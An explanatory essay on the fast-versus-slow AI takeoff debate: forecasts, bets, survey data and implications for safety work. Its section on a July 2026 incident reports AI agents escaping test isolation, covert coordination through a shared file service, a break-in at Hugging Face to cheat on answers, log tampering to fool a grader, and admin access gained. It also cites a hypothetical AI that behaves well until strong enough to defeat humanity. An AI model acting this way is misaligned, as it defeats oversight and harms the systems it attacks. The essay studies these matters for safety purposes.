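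Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is already predicting that earlier AI will not transform the world before AGI arrives. If it does, the takeoff is slow, even if a fundamentally different AGI comes later. A believer in fast takeoff could expect ordinary AI to stop somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but Christiano asked why it would stop there. He also disagreed that one or two bits of evidence were too few to matter. Each bit changes the odds by a factor of two, so ten are enough to take someone from 99.9% confidence to about 50%, and people can't keep ignoring them one at a time.

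Christiano is right that rising revenue must eventually count against a fast takeoff as he defines it. But the size of the effect, a factor of 3, comes from a probability range he chose himself, so it is better understood as an illustration than as a measurement.

The test also doesn't measure how quickly revenue grows. An increase from about $1 billion in 2023 to $100 billion by July 2026 is roughly fourfold growth a year. If AI's whole contribution to the economy grew that fast until it made up most of world output, the takeoff could fail Christiano's four-year-doubling test, even though every new revenue record had counted as evidence for a slow takeoff. This is only a possibility, because revenue growth usually slows as an industry gets larger.

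### A forecast about the size of jumps

Olympiad scores and revenue mostly test how fast AI improves. A test of continuity has to show whether a single idea can replace years of spending. In September 2021, Christiano said he would be surprised by an idea that improved AI more than quadrupling its computing power would. He expected that threshold to fall as the AI industry grew.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, had been a much bigger jump. By Christiano's reading of the original paper, it matched the previous best results with about a hundredth of the computing power for translation from English into German, and about a tenth for French. The German figure surprised him, and he accepted that it counted against his view. He thought another tenfold gain in translation would also count significantly against it, because more people were now working on translation. Yudkowsky expected more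 gains as large as the transformer's and thought AGI would need at least one more big insight and perhaps as many as four.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on what would count by imagining that DeepMind released an excellent translation program in 2023. Christiano would be most surprised if it matched the previous best system using a tenth of the computing power to train. Yudkowsky doubted that any company would publish such a comparison for an expensive model. He was more interested in cases where an old method stopped improving and no realistic amount of computing power could make it catch up.

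He was right about the missing data. Leading companies now publish little about how much computing power they use for training, so outsiders can't properly score the forecast. OpenAI's o1 is a plausible candidate for a jump of more than fourfold, since its results on competition mathematics were years ahead of the 2021 forecasts. But it uses much more computing power per answer than earlier models, so it is hard to compare them fairly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months after OpenAI first made o1 available, so even if the method was a large jump, it did not give OpenAI a long lead.

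## What difference does takeoff speed make to safety work?

People had to choose safety projects before anyone had won the bets, so they had to guess what the world would look like when AI became dangerous. Those who expected a fast takeoff pictured a very different world from those who expected a slow one.

In his 2018 post, Christiano said that in a slow takeoff it would be obvious, well before AI could kill everyone, that it was going to transform the world. Researchers would have time to try different safety methods, and governments would have time to understand the technology and respond. But this would all happen within a few years, while everything else was changing, so "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

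Scott Alexander described the practical consequences of takeoff speed in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study AI that is slightly below human level and correct their mistakes. Many companies and governments shape the outcome, so people have plenty of chances to influence it, but nobody is in charge. In a fast takeoff, most people still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Safety methods have to work the first time, even though nobody has been able to test them on a comparable system. But the team that builds the AI has complete control, and a sensible team could do everything right without persuading a government. Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering government and company policy, and the less on perfecting technical details in advance.

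Technical research is still useful if takeoff is slow, but researchers would choose different projects. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in April 2022 that takeoff speed affects who will do the work. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the few people already worried about it do most of the research and should try to solve the problem themselves. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems misbehave first in ways similar to the dangerous ones, and companies employ many people to fix them. Researchers in 2022 should then look for the parts of the problem that those people will neglect. Shlegeris called this a "weird collaboration across time", because it depends on predicting what will be obvious to others years later.

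His examples included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers, and using existing AI to help people check the work of newer AI. He had once seen these as proposals for companies to adopt, but now expected companies to use simple versions of them anyway. On this view, the researchers who developed these methods had helped mainly by working out the limits of what the methods could do.

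### Why slow does not mean safe

One of Christiano's first readers argued that a slow takeoff is in some ways more dangerous than a fast one. Making an AI safe probably makes it less capable. In a fast takeoff, the first powerful AI faces only human opponents, so a safe one needs only enough ability to stop anyone from building an unsafe one. In a slow takeoff, several very capable AIs may already be in use, some of them unsafe, and a safe AI has to compete with them despite its reduced ability.

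Safety work can put a developer at a considerable disadvantage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring AI systems for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that power for something else.

Another reader agreed that neither slow nor fast takeoff is simply easier to survive, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. The reader also warned against preparing one plan for each simple scenario, because the real world will be messier than any of those scenarios and every plan might fail.

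A slow takeoff may also be too short. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but still terrifying. Davidson's middle estimate of about three years would leave little time to react, and he expected AI to become significantly superhuman within another year. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Institutions designed in advance may also no longer fit a world that AI has changed.

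Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would lead to an adequate response. When Christiano wrote that everyone would probably be alarmed before powerful AI arrived, Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that the world had been alarmed about Covid too. He said regulators had still moved at their usual slow pace, and rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He thought safety researchers enjoyed imagining an event that would prove them right and get all their favourite policies considered.

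He also described how he expected developers to react to an early warning, such as a fairly weak AI beginning to avoid some of the actions that its operators would notice and dislike. Most likely, the operators would be pleased that it was behaving so well. If they were unusually careful, they would stop and try to fix the problem but fail, and then either they or somebody else would carry on anyway. Slow takeoff may provide warnings, but they help only if developers understand them, know what to do and can stop their competitors from ignoring them.

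### The overhang argument

If time during takeoff is especially valuable, people might want takeoff to last longer. OpenAI's leaders thought building AGI sooner was one way to slow takeoff down. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that many at the company considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet knows how to use for AGI.

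Suppose the world's chips could run twice as many copies of an AGI each year. If developers find a working design when there are enough chips for 1,000 copies, the AGI starts out equivalent to one large laboratory, and its owners have to wait for more chips to expand it much. If they find the same design ten years later, there are enough chips for about a million copies on the first day.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt by outsiders to put OpenAI's case as strongly as possible, adds that developers could coordinate more easily while there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most worried about safety. It also argues that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems, governments usually regulate products that already exist, and people adapt to AI by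 using it. A ban on large training runs could therefore backfire if chips kept accumulating during the ban.

Whether a pause in AI development helps safety work depends largely on how much more a month of that work is worth during takeoff than before it. One reader guessed that a six-month pause would remove about three months later on, because hardware would keep improving during the pause and progress would partly catch up afterwards. On that guess, pausing is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as an earlier month. Another reader thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research, because experience with recent models had already shown that some early assumptions were wrong. At that rate, the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

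Critics objected that companies can build AGI sooner but cannot choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. In one reader's example, which used made-up numbers, building AGI sooner lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0% if takeoff is going to be fast and alignment is hard. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, it raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Someone who considers both cases equally likely would put the chance of survival at 25% with faster development and 3% with slower development. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 50% guess, and nobody had measured how much an overhang matters.

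The argument also assumes that the supply of chips grows at the same pace whatever AI companies do, but the commercial success of AI gave companies a reason to buy far more chips. Building AI early used up spare computing power, but it also made the total grow faster. By February 2024 critics were pointing out that Altman's own ambitions to expand chip production undercut his argument. If scarce computing power makes takeoff safer, limiting chip production is an obvious policy. One reader thought this would be easier than limiting software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain in a handful of countries.

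The claim about coordination was more accurate. In mid-2026, people discussing a slowdown thought China was a harder problem than rivalry between American companies. But an early start helps only if developers use the easier years to reach an agreement. In July 2026, their employees were still asking for the tools that would make an agreement possible.

### A warning in July 2026

People in AI safety use the term "warning shot" for a frightening failure that does not do irreparable harm. OpenAI used it for an incident that month in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

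OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a shared file service into a message board, used it to reach the internet and searched other companies' computers for answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put the number of agents using the board at about 1,200. Most already had the right answers by cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers.

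Smaller failures preceded the Hugging Face breach, as one would expect in a slow takeoff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and found a way onto the internet | One team saw some of this, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered |
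| Late June | Gained administrator access to the file service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Repaired it and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed, began stopping the tests and disclosed the incident |

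OpenAI believed its repairs had solved the problem, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents recreated the message board by a different method within two days. This is close to the reaction Yudkowsky had described, in which developers see a warning, misunderstand it and carry on.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the break-in itself. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It did so partly because of the incident and partly because it had found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller-scale training continued. In the week after the disclosure, Altman was in Washington to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging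 Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). By November, the public could use a version of Astra.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also reacted, asking the American government in a statement to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The break-in was probably only one cause, since the statement was about automating AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also attributes the change of mood to a summer of rapid advances.

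A Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Alexander writes in *The Hugging Face Incident* that the act would require companies to be able to turn off their AI quickly. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators at a 30 September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, and that Altman declined an invitation to testify.

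Yudkowsky was therefore too pessimistic about what people would be willing to discuss. Two leading companies publicly supported preparing for a slowdown within days of the disclosure, and Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, congratulated Yudkowsky because a cause he had championed had gone mainstream. Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement too little, too late. Yudkowsky's point about competitors has proved more accurate. Alexander guessed that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and many in the industry gave similar reasons for not stopping alone.

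Researchers also learned from the incident, as Christiano had expected. OpenAI went back through its training records, found that this kind of cheating had increased during training, which had then reinforced it, and used these findings to improve its monitoring. Outside researchers could do much less. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* noted that METR and Redwood could examine only one week of activity and answer seven questions. They could not run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. To read the transcripts, they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a minor part in the attack. Researchers could study the dangerous systems that a slow takeoff produces, but only if the systems' owners give them access.

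None of this shows how fast the last stage will be. Yudkowsky never denied that weaker AI would come first, and said that after any takeoff people could point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. He and Alexander both worried about an AI that knows people would shut it down if they saw a warning sign. In Alexander's example from 2022, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to defeat humanity, so its best strategy is to behave well for a year. The agents of July 2026 tried to tamper with logs to fool the automatic grader, but the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people.

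## Who changed their minds, and why?

Hardly any of the main participants in the dispute have switched sides. Most made smaller changes, such as revising a probability, an expected date or a research plan. A dash in the table marks a period with no clear, dated statement about takeoff speed.

| Person | Around 2013 | Around 2018 | 2021–2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Fast takeoff, probably led by one project | Fast; AI had outrun even his own views (2017) | Fast; GPT-3 went further still | Admits AI is crossing the human range more slowly than he expected (2025) |
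| Hanson | No single project outgrows the rest of the world (2014) | The same (2017) | — | No known change |
| Christiano | Sudden, unexpected leap "very unlikely" | Slow takeoff likelier | About a one-in-three chance of fast takeoff | 40–50% for fast takeoff by his own test, under 10% for anything more abrupt |
| Kokotajlo | — | — | 70% for fast takeoff, about 85% by Christiano's test | An intelligence explosion measured in months (2025) |
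| Cotra | — | — | Defends Christiano's view; moves her timelines earlier | — |
| Ngo | — | — | Small move towards very fast takeoff (2020); thinks Christiano has a strong case (2021) | — |
| Shlegeris | — | — | Plans research around what a slow takeoff would bring (2022) | — |

Yudkowsky changed his mind more because of events than arguments. He said AlphaGo Zero and then GPT-3 showed that simple designs could do more than he had claimed. He described a spectrum of views with Hanson at one end and himself far toward the other, and thought reality had repeatedly turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than he was. In 2021 he still thought reality might be "again more extreme along the Eliezer-Hanson axis than Eliezer".

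In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded a point that supports the case for a slow takeoff. He had once drawn a scale of intelligence on which a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee. When someone wrote that recent AI showed the chart was completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the two, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. If so, AI went from that level to the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad in about a year, although it hasn't progressed as far in every field. Yudkowsky later clarified that he had been wrong about how long the crossing would take. He did not withdraw his claim that there is a vast space above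 human intelligence, and his case for a fast takeoff depends mostly on that claim.

Hanson did not change his position. He treated AlphaGo Zero as one more tool, and he has not announced a change of mind in response to large language models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as having replaced him as the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, partly because Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

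Christiano's opinion of Yudkowsky's scenario may hardly have changed in ten years. His estimates seem to show a large shift, but he was answering different questions. Reducing Suffering, a website that began collecting views on takeoff in 2014, quotes him as thinking it "very unlikely that there will be rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments in AI". By 2022 he gave fast takeoff, as defined by his four-year-doubling test, about one chance in three, and he later raised this to 40% to 50% in response to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. He still gave less than 10% to the more abrupt scenarios, which are closer to what he had called very unlikely.

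Ngo reconsidered one argument at a time. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he criticised Christiano's answer to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, but reported "only a small update towards very fast takeoff". He warned that the arguments were speculative and covered only a few of the relevant factors. A year later, he used Christiano's arguments to challenge Yudkowsky. Shlegeris changed his plans more than his forecast, after realising that takeoff speed affects who will do the safety research.

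### Short timelines and slow takeoff

Kokotajlo reached his view partly by reasoning about timelines. After the 2021 debate, he pointed out that it is hard to believe in both Christiano's slow takeoff and AGI within ten years. If AGI arrived in 2030, he reasoned, Christiano's view implied that world output would double over 2025 to 2028 and again in 2029. Growth should therefore have been picking up around the time he was writing, but he saw no sign of it. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that AGI within a decade would probably mean a fast takeoff.

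Kokotajlo also had an economic reason. Cotra had modeled how much more computing power developers would need to create transformative AI with the ideas of the day, and Kokotajlo gave more weight than Christiano to the low end of her range. If less than a ten-million-fold increase would be enough, he argued, then companies in 2021 were overlooking something enormously valuable. Christiano's case for gradual progress assumes that companies rarely overlook such opportunities.

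Anyone who accepts that early AGI and slow takeoff conflict has to become less confident in one of them. Kokotajlo said that Cotra and Christiano mostly came to doubt that AGI would arrive within ten years, while he mostly came to doubt that takeoff would be slow. Both responses can be reasonable, because the result depends on how confident a person was in each belief beforehand. If someone treats timelines and takeoff speed as independent and then rules out the combination of early AGI and slow takeoff, they lose more confidence in whichever of the two they thought less likely.

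| | AGI within ten years: before | After | Fast takeoff: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| Second person | 20% | 5% | 20% | 24% |

Both people accept the same argument, but the first ends up much more confident of a fast takeoff, while the second mainly becomes more doubtful about early AGI.

The conflicting positions are technically compatible, because a four-year doubling can begin while growth is still ordinary. If world output grew by about 3% a year in 2026 and 2027, as the IMF expects, and then by about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029, it would have doubled over the four years. A one-year doubling could then start in 2030 and still pass Christiano's test. But the growth rate would have to rise more than tenfold in a single year, which would hardly look gradual to anyone living through it.

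Cotra shortened her timelines but still expected gradual progress. Her model had put transformative AI at about 2052, and in 2022 she brought her own estimate forward to 2040, partly because of Davidson's work on how AI would speed up its own development. His middle estimate for takeoff was three years, so in his model progress can be continuous and transformative AI can still arrive fairly early.

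Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have moved in the direction one would expect from Kokotajlo's argument. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that the site's median date for AGI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The site's probability of a slow takeoff, by Christiano's test, also fell between the 2021 debate and April 2025. The two questions may have attracted different forecasters, and nobody asked them why they changed their answers.

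Kokotajlo complained that both sides, himself included, had spent too much time trading historical analogies and too little modelling how events would unfold. He had tried such modelling in *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 year-by-year story, and it led him to lean further towards expecting a fast takeoff. By 2025 he had helped write another scenario, *AI 2027*. He and Scott Alexander went through that scenario's intelligence explosion month by month in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

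### How readers received "Takeoff speeds"

Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, and its comments record some changes of mind as they happened. In 2018 several readers of Christiano's post moved towards his view. One credited the section on chimpanzees, because they had never noticed that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for general intelligence. The same reader had associated slow takeoff with people who underrated how powerful AI could become, but now saw that someone could expect both a slow takeoff and very powerful AI. Another had thought slow takeoff was a reason not to worry, because existing institutions would cope. The site's editors featured the post, partly because the chimpanzee argument had surprised so many people.

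One reader who already knew Christiano's view moved the other way, having expected a long, careful defence of it to contain stronger arguments. Christiano took this well, answering that people who already know his views "should update away half the time" when they hear his reasons. He was right that updates should go both ways, because if hearing a case could only ever raise someone's confidence, that person should have been more confident before hearing it.

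Yudkowsky was not persuaded either. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, he said that Grace's companion piece had raised the level of the debate by a lot, but that many steps needed more detail. Hominids got better at science very quickly, and he did not see why this observation was answered by the fact that evolution had not been selecting for scientific ability.

Fourteen months after Christiano and AI Impacts published their pieces on takeoff speeds, a reader asked for rebuttals in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*. The reader had found none by an established researcher that was longer than a comment, and was giving less weight to expert support for fast takeoff the longer none appeared. Someone else accepted the arguments for continuous progress but had not fully adopted the conclusion, because so many people still believed in fast takeoff. A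 third person, who was not committed to fast takeoff, replied to the question with some intuitions against the two pieces, but asked people not to move further towards slow takeoff just because they found those intuitions weak.

The silence was poor evidence, since Yudkowsky did have objections and set them out at length in September 2021. After MIRI published them, opinion moved back towards him. Rafael Harth, a reader, asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1, strongly with Christiano, to 9, strongly with Yudkowsky. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the median moved from 5 to 7. Metaculus's probability of a slow takeoff also fell by about four points. Alexander judged that Christiano had won overall but Yudkowsky had gained ground. Alexander himself moved towards Christiano on one point, becoming convinced that the comparison between chimpanzees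 and humans deserved less weight.

Some of the apparent change may be in vocabulary. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* discusses the claim that people worried about AI have moved from predicting an ultra-fast explosion in a single "seed" AI to more moderate scenarios. It distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous, which people often confuse. Someone who switches from predicting the first to predicting the second may still expect a very fast takeoff.

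All this is weak evidence about the community as a whole. People who comment are a small and unusual share of readers, and those who changed their minds have more reason to write than those who didn't. Harth's survey was informal, and the people most interested in the debate were the most likely to respond. A later reviewer's claim that Christiano's post had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly" is also just one person's impression.

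### What AI researchers expected

The forum's readers are not typical of people who build AI. Reducing Suffering plotted 23 people's views on takeoff speed against their years of experience in commercial software, and those with more experience tended to expect a slower takeoff. Its author said the graph was not particularly trustworthy, as he had made it in a few hours, mostly using people whose views he already knew. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the 23, replied that people can be too close to something to see the big picture. He gave the example of Uber drivers he had asked, who were not worried about self-driving cars.

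In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts on how soon after reaching human level machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The mean for two years was higher, at 19%, because some experts gave much larger figures.

Katja Grace and her colleagues put similar questions to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They defined human-level AI as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some respondents whether global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within two years or thirty years of human-level AI (the full question is in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). They asked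 others how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to that argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the median answers.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
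|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic technological speedup within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

Between 213 and 232 people answered each question in 2016, between 339 and 386 in 2022, and between 281 and 299 in 2023.

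*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, summed up the answers by calling explosive progress after human-level AI "possible but improbable". The typical respondent seems to have thought so in 2023 as well, despite ChatGPT and GPT-4. The year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys, then to 2047 in the third, only a year later, but their typical estimate of how quickly AI would progress afterwards did not change.

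Opinion may have shifted slightly without changing the medians, because they are all round numbers, which many people choose. AI Impacts found that 51% of respondents in 2016 and 54% in 2022 gave the intelligence explosion argument about even odds or better of being correct. With samples of this size, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The answers also provide little evidence about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. The survey's two-year period starts when machines can do everything better and more cheaply than people, and Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before then. Someone who agreed with him could give a high or a low figure for those two years, depending on how much of the speedup they thought would already have happened. No question covered economic growth in the preceding four years.

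There are also good reasons to doubt the figures' precision. Only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, and wording greatly affected their forecasts. The date by which they gave even odds of full automation moved from 2047 to 2116 when the researchers asked about every occupation instead of every task. Nobody knows whether wording matters as much for the questions about an intelligence explosion, but respondents had even less experience to draw on for those.

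More recent studies have been smaller. In August 2025 METR (2025) reported on a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about AI that speeds up AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers still divided over whether intelligence explosions are possible and when they might come. It deliberately sampled people with varied views from leading laboratories and among published specialists, which is a good way to find out what people disagree about but cannot show how many hold each opinion.

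### Looking back at the 2021 debate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, reread part of the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano after AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad. He thought Christiano looked "mildly better" because Christiano had predicted larger effects, revenue and investment before AGI, and smoother improvement in programming. But he counted Nvidia against Christiano and the olympiad bet in Yudkowsky's favour. He found the comparison difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions, and he hoped someone would systematically grade both sides' older forecasts.

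People disagree even about what the older forecasts were. A former MIRI employee remembered Yudkowsky as expecting AI to go from almost no intellectual ability to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Others read the chart with the village idiot and Einstein as a claim about how far intelligence can exceed the human level, which recent AI has not tested. Alexander once illustrated what people meant by a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun. Actual models have improved over years instead of a month.

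Some participants think this slow crossing reflects the way developers train language models. Imitating human writing quickly brings a model to roughly an ordinary person's level, because the internet is full of examples. Going further is slower, because far less text shows how an exceptional mind works and people have to invent new methods at each step. If so, a different kind of AI could still go from nothing to superintelligence in one training run. Greenblatt disagreed that progress had slowed, because the length of task that models could complete had kept growing smoothly after developers came to rely less on scaling up imitation, and if anything was growing faster.

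Another participant thought it was too early to judge, because takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun. World output had not doubled in four years, and AI had not visibly affected its growth. On that view, the evidence so far came from the approach to takeoff and was of little use for judging takeoff itself. Someone replied that takeoff was already under way in a form nobody had expected, since AI was better than most people at some things and was speeding up work in programming and mathematics. But Christiano had predicted that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. If takeoff has started in a world that still looks fairly normal, it is closer to what he called fast.

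One participant admitted to being mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but would still bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail. This participant argued that fast takeoff was always a claim about what happens once AI can do AI research by itself, and that developers were scaling up their models much faster than the models were adding economic value. A second participant answered that AI was already doing some of that research. They guessed that it was automating closer to 20% than 1% of their own work, and could not see why going from 99.99% to 100% automation should suddenly change everything.
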